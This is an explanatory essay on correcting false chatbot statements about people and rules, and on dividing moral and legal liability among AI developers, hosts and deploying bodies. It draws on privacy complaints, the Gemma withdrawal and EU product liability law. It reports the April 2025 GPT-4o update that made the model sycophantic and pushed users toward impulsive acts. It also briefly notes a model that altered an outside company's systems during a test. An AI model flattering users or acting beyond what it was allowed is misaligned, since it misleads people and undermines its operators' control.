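OpenAI has a formal process for correcting false information about a person. One federal and three provincial privacy regulators in Canada examined it while investigating ChatGPT. They published their findings on 6 May 2026 in a long report and in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

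The person applies through OpenAI's privacy portal or by email, with links to the chats and enough detail to show that the statement is false. OpenAI checks that the information relates to the applicant, for example through an email address or telephone number. It then tests whether the model produces the statement and decides what to do, considering whether the applicant is a public figure.

If OpenAI agrees that the statement is false, it may try to correct the error by fine-tuning the model. If it can't, it adds the applicant's name or other verified details to a blocklist. Filters then block the reply when those details appear in a user's question or ChatGPT's answer.

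The identity check is a serious weakness because someone with a common name may be unable to prove that a statement is about them, and OpenAI then neither corrects nor blocks it. The company gave the regulators no figures on how often this happens. An email address is probably poor evidence when the complaint is about an invented story, since the story is unlikely to include one.

OpenAI has since added two measures that don't require it to block everything about a person. After a correction request, it can prompt ChatGPT to search the web for current information when someone asks about the applicant. It can also block a single detail about a public figure. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada accepted that these measures, together with OpenAI's others, give people an adequate way to correct what ChatGPT tells users about them. But the regulators investigated only GPT-3.5 and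 GPT-4, which OpenAI has retired.

The benefits applicant couldn't use this process to correct the false €1,800 income limit, because the error is about a rule and not about her.

### The developer's means of repair

The developer can quickly block a name, turn on web search or change the system prompt, but these fixes work only in the products where it applies them. A filter in ChatGPT may not protect people who use another company's product built on the same model. Blocking a name can also prevent true answers, including answers about other people with that name, though OpenAI says it takes shared names into account.

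Retraining changes the model itself. A developer can fine-tune the current model, which could damage related answers just as it could if a city did it, or correct the training data for the next model. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it can't currently remove one person's information from a trained model, because each training step depends on all the earlier ones. It now uses a filter to mask personal information in its training data, which helps with future models but not the current one.

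The developer can also return to an earlier version. This works well for a fault that an update introduced, but it can't correct an error that the earlier version also made, such as a wrong date of birth. It also removes any improvements that came with the update.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, telling people what they seemed to want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

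The company watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT's users had a partial fix about three days after the rollout began and the old model back after about five, without having to install anything.

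OpenAI first explained the fault in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), writing that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May. In post-training, OpenAI rewards a model for responses that score well, and the update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. People sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that this score and other changes together weakened the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

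OpenAI missed the problem partly because none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Its general tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to stop a release, to add tests for sycophancy, and to announce even small updates with their known limitations.

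The quick reversal is good evidence that central repair works. But OpenAI had also introduced the fault through a central update, which reached everyone within two days. It hadn't announced the update properly because it expected the change to be subtle. The explanation of the causes is OpenAI's own, and the company called part of it an early assessment. Outsiders could see that ChatGPT had become less flattering, but they could not examine the scores that OpenAI blamed.

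### The right to correction in European law

Article 16 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay. Article 5 requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, and Article 15 lets people ask for a copy of their data and any available information about its source. An organisation normally has a month to respond to a request. If it refuses, the person can complain to a data protection authority, which can order a correction and impose a fine.

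The Austrian privacy group noyb has used these rules against OpenAI twice. Its first complaint, on 29 April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. Fortune (2024) identified him as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the company said it couldn't correct the data and couldn't block the date without blocking everything about him. It also didn't disclose the source of the information. Two years later, OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it could block single details about public figures, so at least that part of its answer is out of date.

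The second complaint was about a much more damaging answer. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) describes the complaint, filed in Norway on 20 March 2025, in which noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the statement, fine-tune the model and pay a fine.

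By then ChatGPT had started searching the web when people asked who someone was, and it had stopped repeating the story about Holmen. noyb replied that the false data might still be in the model, and that the GDPR covers data a company processes internally as well as data it shows to users. It also said that OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT "can make mistakes" was no substitute for accuracy.

noyb is on firmer ground about the answers than about the weights. Readers may believe a false accusation however the model produced it, and a warning at the bottom of the screen doesn't correct it. But a model that has never learned someone's birthday may guess, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's. In such a case there may be no stored date to correct, and the best repair would be to make the model admit that it doesn't know. noyb itself complained that ChatGPT gave a date instead of doing this.

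Lawyers also disagree about whether an invented statement counts as personal data. Meyerdierks and Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), argue that it depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. The story about Holmen probably appears factual, because it includes real details and a specific prison sentence.

### Where the complaints stand

Neither of noyb's complaints has produced a decision. The Austrian authority attempted a settlement in May 2024, then decided in September that the case was not its alone to handle, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which handles such cases because OpenAI's main European office is there, passed the case to a complaints unit in January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* case list still showed it as pending two years and five months after filing. Holmen's complaint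 has also moved to Ireland, and noyb listed it as pending after a year and eight months.

The Irish Data Protection Commission has closed another complaint against OpenAI, from someone in the Netherlands who had asked in June 2023 for the personal data used to train its models. According to the Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI eventually supplied a copy of the personal data it held and explained that it had no index for finding everything about one individual in its training data. It searched for the person's email address, found nothing, and promised to filter their verified details out of future training.

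The complainant wrote in October 2024 that they were still dissatisfied, but did not reply when the Commission later asked whether they accepted the outcome. The Commission treated the matter as settled in 2025, about a year and a half after the complaint, and did not rule on whether OpenAI's answers complied with the law.

Other European regulators have been more critical. According to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*, a task force of data protection authorities concluded that warning users about errors was not enough to satisfy the accuracy rule. In November 2024 Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million for several breaches, and Chiara (2025) lists the accuracy rule among them. A court in Rome annulled that decision on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC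 Land reports that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

In Canada, the federal regulator considers its complaint against OpenAI well-founded but conditionally resolved. OpenAI disagreed with the findings but agreed to further changes. It must send the regulators evidence every quarter until it has made all the changes. The Alberta and British Columbia regulators still hold that the company lacks valid consent for the personal information it collected from the web.

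The developer's own process is therefore likely to correct a false statement faster than a complaint to a regulator. If the developer refuses, a complaint is still worth making because a regulator can demand evidence that the developer wouldn't give to an individual.

### Google's withdrawal of Gemma from AI Studio

Google's Gemma models are open-weight, and people could also use them in AI Studio, a Google website for developers. In autumn 2025 someone asked Gemma whether Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been accused of rape. The answer contained an invented accusation and links to news articles that did not exist. TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model after a U.S. Senator's encounter* quotes her reply that there had never been such an accusation. She had already questioned Google at a Senate hearing about false claims concerning the activist Robby Starbuck,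 who had sued the company.

Google announced on 31 October that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio. According to VentureBeat, Google said that it had never intended Gemma as a consumer product and that non-developers had been asking it factual questions. The removal made the public less likely to come across Gemma but did not change the model's weights. Developers could still use it through Google's API, and anyone who had downloaded the weights still had them.

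Senator Marsha Blackburn objected to this in a second letter on 21 November. According to her office's summary, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), she wrote that Google acknowledged Gemma was still fully accessible to developers. She added that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications, so Google had not contained the model. She demanded that the company shut its models down until it could control them.

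She was right that the removal could not contain Gemma, but Google could not shut down the copies on other people's computers. She also argued in her letter that Google knew how to prevent such statements, because its closed Gemini model did not make the accusation when asked the same question. This evidence is weaker because the Gemini service may search the web or filter its answers.

OpenAI has the same problem with its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. It could withdraw the GPT-4o update, but it could not take back copies of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). A developer can make an open-weight model harder to find by removing it from the main download sites, but Casper and colleagues know of no reliable way to stop people using and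 sharing existing copies.

### Central repair and downloaded copies compared

| | Closed model | Downloaded copy of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours for a new system prompt; about a day for the GPT-4o rollback | As fast as the person running it acts, which may be never |
| Reach | Everyone who uses the service | Only that copy |
| Refusing an unwanted change | Possible only while the developer offers the old version | Keep the old files |
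| Proof of repair | New test answers and the developer's account | Tests of the old and new files side by side |

Central repair has a clear advantage when the error could hurt someone who isn't using the model. Holmen couldn't have asked every ChatGPT user to install a correction. But its speed depends partly on whether the developer is willing to act. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days because it agreed that the model was faulty, while Schrems was still waiting for a decision more than two years after he complained. A city with its own copy of a model can start a repair the same day without having to persuade the developer.

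The city also decides whether to accept the developer's next version. Customers of a closed service may lose a model that works well for them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT, then brought GPT-4o back after users complained, but the decision was the company's. Hosting an open-weight model on someone else's service carries a similar risk. Google didn't tell VentureBeat whether people would keep the projects they had built with Gemma in AI Studio. Those people could still download the weights and continue elsewhere if they had suitable hardware.

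The freedom to refuse an update is less attractive when the update corrects a real error, because an operator may never hear about the correction or may refuse it to save money.

A correction is easier to prove when the model's weights are open. An engineer can put the same questions to the old and new versions, use hashes to confirm which files produced the answers, and publish the results for others to reproduce. With a closed model, testers can measure whether the wrong answer has stopped, but they often can't tell why. For example, ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer when it searches the web. If OpenAI still offered the same model through its API without a search tool, a tester could ask it about him there. If the model repeated the story, that would show that web search had only hidden the fault.

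Testing Google's latest Gemma files, however good the result, wouldn't show what older copies output. Blackburn can complain to Google, but other companies and individuals run the applications she described. To stop the accusation everywhere, she would have to find each operator and persuade them to block it or replace the model.

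## Who should answer for a wrong answer

Senator Blackburn blamed Google for failing to contain Gemma, even though other people were running many of the copies. Whether that is fair depends on what makes someone responsible for a machine's output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists three conditions that most philosophical accounts share: the person had some control over what happened, could have known that harm might follow, and was free to act differently. Nobody forces a company to release a model or a city to put one on its website, so most of the argument is about control and knowledge.

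### How hidden systems weaken both conditions

Several organisations share control of a deployed AI system, and harm can come from the way their parts combine. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine a company's mental health chatbot. An employee tells it they feel overwhelmed, a database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. An open-weight model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the moment of stress leads to a formal report. Each part may have worked as its supplier intended, so it is hard to tell whose action caused the harm.

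Secrecy also limits what a model's users can know about it. In 2016 a civil society organisation analysed the risk scores of 7,000 defendants in the United States, where judges in several states used such scores in sentencing and parole decisions. It found that the scores predicted reoffending poorly and seemed racially biased. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, whether or not the analysis was right, the judges didn't fully understand how the tool calculated the scores, because the algorithm was proprietary. They therefore had little basis for deciding when to distrust the scores.

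Ignorance is a good excuse only for people who couldn't have found out. The city can't read a closed model's weights, but it could have run its 400-question test before launch. It would then have known the risk, though not the cause, and knowing the risk is enough to require it to act.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Accountability is the obligation to explain an outcome, put it right and bear the consequences. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding it. She returned to the argument as a co-author of Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. Her starting point is that people are to blame for a harm when their faulty action caused it, and she described four barriers that stop anyone from stepping forward to accept blame:

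- Many people contribute to a system, so it's hard to tell whose action caused the harm.
- Developers treat bugs as inevitable, so an error stops looking like anybody's fault.
- People blame the computer, which draws attention away from the humans who could answer.
- Software companies own their products but use terms of service to refuse liability for them.

A city that tells the applicant "the AI made a mistake" puts up two of these barriers. Kalai and colleagues showed that a newly pre-trained model will make some false statements, but the city could have kept this one off its website with a short program that picked the right row.

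Cooper and colleagues combine Nissenbaum's argument with a definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify itself to a "forum". The forum can question that party, judge it and perhaps impose a penalty. It can include the people harmed, their lawyers, journalists and regulators. The party that answers to the forum need not be the one at fault. A society may choose an organisation to answer because it can pay, or because it is best able to explain what happened. This helps the applicant. She is unlikely ever to identify the engineer or official whose decision led to her wrong answer, but she could still have a right to a reply from the city.

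### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that when machines learn, there may be nobody it would be fair to hold responsible. He starts with ordinary products, such as a candle. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns the house down is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no normal instructions for using a candle allow for explosions. Control passes to the user because the user knows what to expect from the instructions, even unwritten ones.

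A learning machine upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since it was installed. Neural networks add another difficulty, since people can't look up what a network has stored or see what is missing, and can only test it and watch what it does. Matthias thought it unjust to blame people for machine behaviour they couldn't control. He also thought society wouldn't give up such machines, because they do work that simpler, verifiable programs can't.

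Parts of this fit language models badly. The elevator keeps learning while in use, but a language model's weights stay fixed until someone trains it again. Auditors who have the weights can also trace some of what a network computes, though far from all of it. The gap is therefore narrower than Matthias described, but his point about prediction still holds because no developer can predict how its model will answer every question.

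The main reply is that people can answer for the earlier decision to sell or use a machine whose errors they couldn't predict. Matthias anticipates this reply in a footnote. He accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevator without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. In the benefits case, the city did have a safer option, since an ordinary calculator can look up an income limit, but it chose a less predictable tool.

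Matthias also rejects statistics as an answer. He says that knowing 97% of elevators run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee that a particular one won't fail. Likewise, you can't tell from a 9% error rate which applicant will get the wrong limit. But people often answer for risks they knowingly impose on strangers. A tyre company that knows some of its tyres will burst can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which ones.

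In some cases, blame seems unfair. Suppose the developer, the host and the city all tested carefully, but one answer in 100,000 was wrong. Somebody could still compensate the person who received it. Matthias mentions taxes and insurance as ways of sharing the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

### When blame falls on the nearest person

People rarely leave an accident unexplained, and they may blame someone who had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the human closest to it.

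One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running.

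In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's own automatic braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Before investigators had reported any of this, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver could be charged.

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. News reports blamed the computer instead of the technicians, which Elish attributes partly to timing. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already spent months on the case and traced the fault to the manufacturer. This single case suggests that a technical investigation can protect a machine's operators from blame if it happens before the public decides who is at fault.

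In the benefits case, the people at risk of being blamed are the official who uploads the pages, the caseworker who handles the complaint, and the applicant, since the city may tell her she should have checked. An article on AIhub adds that people in these positions also do the routine corrections that prevent most failures, while the AI gets credit for being reliable. If caseworkers correct the wrong limit whenever someone phones, the assistant will look more accurate than it is.

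### Responsibility according to control

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the Drupal website software, wants to divide responsibility by asking who could have prevented the harm. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), he observes that open weights "unbundle" the control that a closed developer keeps. The developer decides how to train and test the model and whether to release it. A site such as Hugging Face decides what to display about a model's origin and how to check the files. The company that builds a product decides which data and tools the model can access, what needs human approval and what to record. Users answer for deliberate misuse.

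He compares this with Drupal, whose code anyone can copy. The owner of a fraudulent website that runs on Drupal is responsible for the fraud. But the Drupal project decides how to handle reports of security flaws, and it is responsible for how well it does that. The principle is attractive because it gives each party duties it can carry out. For example, a city would check its own documents, and Moonshot would clean its own training data.

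Control can exist mainly on paper. A city could make one clerk responsible for reviewing thousands of answers a day, and its procedures would show that a human controlled the output. Buytaert guards against this by asking for "meaningful" control, but someone still has to find out who had it, and the party with the most control often holds the evidence. He accepts that open weights make it harder to say who is responsible. His principle doesn't settle how to divide the cost when several parties could each have prevented the harm.

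### A heavier burden for whoever withholds evidence

One answer to the problem of evidence is to make whoever withholds the means of inspection show that its part of the system didn't cause the error. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* supports this view by pointing out that outsiders often don't know what developers have withheld or why. If secrecy also protected developers from complaints, they would have a reason to disclose even less. Developers can usually check the hidden part easily, while the person complaining can't check it at all.

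*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proposes something similar for American courts. Someone suing for negligence normally has to produce evidence that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan would let a jury hear the case without further evidence of carelessness if the model was clearly less safe than people could legitimately expect, or if it behaved much like a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong. The proposal covers both open and closed models. It might not help the benefits applicant, because it's unclear whether misreading a table would count as a safety failure.

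The most serious objection to relying on such burdens comes from the same article, in which Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. A developer that measures how often its model misreads tables creates a record that a claimant could use. If it never measures this, it has no evidence to withhold, so a penalty for withholding evidence doesn't apply. Society depends on developers to discover many of the risks, so Ramakrishnan wants regulation before harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate properly. On a smaller scale, a city's contract could require the supplier to test the model on tables before the launch.

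The burden should also depend on what is missing. Nobel and colleagues count operational records and system prompts, as well as weights and data, among the parts of AI that can be more or less open. Applied to the benefits case, their list shows why a developer's openness can't settle every dispute:

| Missing part | What outsiders can't then establish |
|---|---|
| Operational records | Which page and instructions the model received |
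| System prompt | Whether a hidden instruction affected the answer |
| Weights | Where in the model's calculation the error arose |
| Training data | Whether the model could have learned a false figure from a particular page |

If the assistant ran on Olmo 3 and the city deleted its logs, the city would have destroyed the most important evidence, even though Ai2 had published almost everything about the model. A rule based only on whether the model was open would place the blame on the wrong party.

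### Responsibility for a model one can modify

People who can change a model can also repair it, so if they keep running it with a fault they know about, they have chosen to. They usually know more than the developer about how people will use it. Matthias's reasoning about instructions also supports this view, since a manufacturer can describe the machine it sold but not what a buyer later turns it into. When Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1, it chose the new answers and then compressed the model for its customers, so it would be odd to hold DeepSeek accountable for either decision.

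The principle is much harder to defend if it covers everyone who could modify a model. Anyone may download Kimi K3's weights, including a town with no engineers. If access to the weights alone made the town responsible for the model's faults, the town would be safer with a closed model, and a developer could shed its responsibilities by publishing the weights. The rule would also discourage repairs if correcting one fault made a city responsible for all of them. A fairer version would make people responsible for what they changed and for the side effects that reasonable testing would have revealed. The developer would remain responsible for faults in the original.

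### Who can use the right to inspect

The town's position shows a wider problem with treating access as power. In *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* (October 2026), Kelkar argued that open source software originally aimed to free computer users but freed developers instead. In the early decades of computing, users and developers were often the same people. Research laboratories bought a machine, often received the source code with it, and wrote or adapted the programs themselves. Bell Labs licensed its UNIX operating system to university departments for between $150 and $800, and many departments modified it.

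Most computer users now don't write programs, so a right to change the code is of little direct use to them. Kelkar doesn't call this a betrayal, because the world changed around the movement. But he thinks supporters of open-weight AI have different aims and need to decide whom they want to free.

In the benefits case, "the user" could mean an engineer, the city or the applicant. The engineer gains most from published weights. The city gains if it can pay the engineer, and the applicant gains only if someone investigates on her behalf. Journalists, researchers and campaign groups do inspect open models, but they choose what to investigate.

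*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that open source AI also needs public infrastructure and institutions to run and deliver models in the public interest. An institution with its own processors and staff could go further and take complaints. It could run the logged question on the published weights and send the applicant a report in plain language. The institution would have to be independent of the city, because her complaint is against a public body.

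Some people who have the right to test a model's weights lack the means to do it, which also limits the defences a developer can use when the model is wrong. The developer can fairly tell a large company that it could have tested the weights before building a product on them, but can't fairly say this to someone who asked the model about her rent.

### Whether openness should earn an exemption

Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that giving a model away does not reduce what developers owe the people who use it. They still have to take due care, even if the gift is generous and very useful to society. He thinks people have tacitly assumed that the label "open source" brings immunity from liability, which is why critics argue so much over whether particular models deserve the label. He traces the assumption to charitable immunity, a discredited theory that protected charities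 from claims by people they had harmed.

*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares donated code with donated food and blood. Under the common law, giving food away instead of selling it does not change liability. Legislatures have since given donors limited protection. They could do the same for AI, for example by protecting a student who publishes a small model but not a company that publishes a large one and also sells access to it.

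MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, makes a parallel argument about safety reviews. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a test. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that version less thoroughly because of a separate business decision about distribution.

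The best objection to holding open and closed developers to the same rules is that the rules can affect them unequally. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) points out that closed developers can comply more easily with uncertain liability rules because they keep custody of their models. If open developers had to answer for everything strangers later did with a model, they might stop publishing their models, leaving everyone dependent on a few companies whose models outsiders can't inspect.

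This is a good reason not to demand the impossible, such as recalling every copy of Gemma, but a weaker reason to excuse faults that were in the model before its release, when the developer still fully controlled it. A developer can test how well its model reads tables and publish the result whether or not it then publishes the weights. Giving weight to the benefits of openness also doesn't require an exemption. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter forms of liability partly because it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people, so a court could consider an open model's public value when it decides how much care was reasonable.

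### The benefits case under three arrangements

The applicant should be able to take her complaint to the city, whichever model it uses. The city put the assistant on an official website and invited people to rely on it, and it decides who receives the subsidy. She can't tell a host from a developer and shouldn't have to. Once the city has corrected the answer and compensated her for any loss, it can seek an explanation or payment from its suppliers.

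A small city might object that this makes it take the blame for the failures of much larger companies. The objection has some merit, especially if every supplier offers the same one-sided terms. But unlike a pilot or a clerk, the city chose the system and could have decided not to use it. It shouldn't pass the blame down to employees who had no such choice.

How the city and its suppliers should then divide the responsibility depends on the cause and the arrangement:

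| What the investigation finds | Closed model, through its developer's API | Open-weight model, on a host | Model the city modified and runs itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's page was in the input | City | City | City |
| The page was correct, but the model read the wrong row | Developer, and the city if it didn't test | Developer or host, and the city if it didn't test | City if the original model reads the row correctly; otherwise the developer as well |
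| The service cut off the end of a long page | Developer if it gave no warning; otherwise the city | Host if it gave no warning; otherwise the city | City |
| The city kept no record of the input | City | City | City |

With a closed model, the city can show by testing that the model misreads a correct page, but it can't show why, because the developer holds the weights and update history. The developer should have to explain the failure or accept that its model caused it. It would have a better case if it had warned customers that the model often confuses rows in tables, because a city that ignored the warning would have taken the risk knowingly.

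With a hosted open-weight model, the city can pay an engineer to run the same inputs on the published weights. If those weights almost always produce the right row while the hosted version gets 9% wrong, the host has probably changed something, perhaps by compressing the model, and should disclose how it runs the model. If both versions fail equally often, the fault is probably in the weights. The developer should then answer for its testing and documentation, even though it gave the weights away. But the developer may have no contract with the city and no duty to answer the city's questions, a risk the city accepted when it chose the model.

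The city has the most control if it has fine-tuned a model and runs it on its own servers. It holds the log, the training examples and both versions of the weights, so it can't blame anyone else for missing evidence. Its engineers should ask the original and modified models the same questions. If only the modified model confuses the rows, the city introduced the fault. If both do, the developer shares the responsibility, but the city is still accountable because anyone able to fine-tune a model could also have tested it on a two-row table.

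## How the law assigns liability for wrong answers

The applicant may deserve compensation from the city but have no claim that a court would uphold. Legal liability depends on details that hardly matter to the moral argument, such as whether the harm was to her finances or her health. No single law covers wrong answers from AI. The European Union has one law that makes manufacturers pay for defective products and another that regulates AI developers, while each member state has its own rules on carelessness and damage to reputation. In the United States and Canada, courts have mostly applied existing rules on defamation and misleading advice.

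### Software as a product

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The old rules still govern earlier products, but a substantial update makes software a new product, so a model already on sale can later come under the new directive.

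People who claim under the directive have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can legitimately expect or that the law requires, so an assistant that is useless but safe is not defective.

Software now counts as a product under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Its recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, include both software on people's own devices and software they reach over a network, so an open-weight model on a laptop and a closed model behind an API can both be products. The recitals also treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A city that builds its own assistant could be a manufacturer too, because the directive covers products made for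 a publicly funded service.

The directive covers only some kinds of damage, and only damage to individuals. They can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and for the loss of data they don't use professionally. They can also claim for income lost because of an injury. Financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough on its own. The benefits applicant lost only a subsidy, so the directive gives her no claim, whether the model was closed or open.

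Suppose instead that a pharmacy chain builds an assistant on the same model. A parent asks how much of a medicine to give a four-year-old. The page has one row for adults and one for children, the model reads the adult row, and the child becomes seriously ill. The directive covers this damage.

### Whether bad advice can be a defect

The parent would still have to show that a wrong dose makes the assistant defective. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a similar argument, ruling that incorrect health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A column in Austria's *Kronen Zeitung* had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who left it on for about three hours had a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher, Krone. The Court reasoned that the advice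 was a service, which the old directive did not cover, and was not an inherent characteristic of the printed paper.

The new directive keeps part of this distinction. According to the European Parliament and Council, information is not a product, and the liability rules do not apply to the content of media files or e-books or to "the mere source code of software". A developer could argue that a chatbot's reply is also information, and that the child became ill because a parent believed it.

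The parent's best reply is that the mistake came from the software. The pharmacy's page was correct and the program picked the wrong row, whereas Krone's presses reproduced the column exactly as its author wrote it. The recitals refer to damage that software causes "through its execution", and under them a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. They also count live traffic data as a component of a navigation system, so at least some digital information can make a product defective.

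Courts have not yet decided the question under the new directive. The parent's argument seems strongest when software does a defined job, such as looking up a dose, and weakest when a general chatbot repeats a popular myth. A lawsuit in California raises a similar issue under American law. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor alleges inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. The court has not yet tested his account.

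### Evidence and the burden of proof

The directive gives claimants a way to obtain evidence they can't collect themselves. Under Article 9, the parent must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A screenshot might do this, particularly alongside a test in which the assistant gave the adult dose in 36 of 400 questions about children. The court must then order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. That could include the logged input, the update history and the developer's own tests on tables.

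A developer can't refuse to disclose material just because it is a trade secret, but the court can protect it, for example by limiting who attends a hearing. The court can also require a defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form, and to compile a new document from existing evidence. But it apparently can't use Article 9 to make a developer run new tests, so Ramakrishnan's worry that liability might discourage developers from investigating their own models applies here too.

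Article 9 applies only to the parties to the case. If the parent sues the developer and a separate host has the logs, whether the court can order the host to produce them depends on national law. This is more likely to be a problem with an open-weight model, because its developer may never have seen the conversation.

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but lightens it through presumptions, which the defendant can try to rebut:

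| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant doesn't disclose the evidence it has to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
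| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last row matters most for AI. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how the system works or why that makes proof difficult. The parent would need to show only that a defect probably existed and probably caused the illness. The second row could help if a law required the assistant to keep logs and it couldn't.

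These rules don't require a party that withholds evidence to prove that its part of the system was sound. A developer that discloses everything it has can still win if the claimant doesn't show that a defect was likely.

Even auditors with full access to a large model can explain only part of what it computes, so an open-weight developer would seem to have a weak argument if it claimed that proof can't be excessively difficult when anyone can inspect the weights. Published weights would still help the parent, because an expert could ask the original model the dosage question thousands of times, even years later, and report how often it picks the adult row.

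### Updates within the manufacturer's control

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from software within its control, including updates, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates for it.

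This clearly covers closed models. Under the new rules, if OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o had caused someone a medically recognised injury, the company could not have defended itself by showing that the original GPT-4o was safe.

It is less clear how the rule applies to downloaded weights. Google can publish a corrected version of Gemma but can't install it on other people's computers. If publishing counts as supplying an update, Google might have to keep correcting dangerous faults in old releases. If it doesn't, Google's control ends when someone downloads the files, and Google is liable only for faults that were already there. The directive refers to the ability to supply updates and doesn't mention installing them, which favours counting publication as supply. Even then, a developer that had published a correction could reasonably argue that no update was lacking.

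Developers can also defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. It would hardly help the developer of the pharmacy's assistant, because anyone can test a model on a two-row table.

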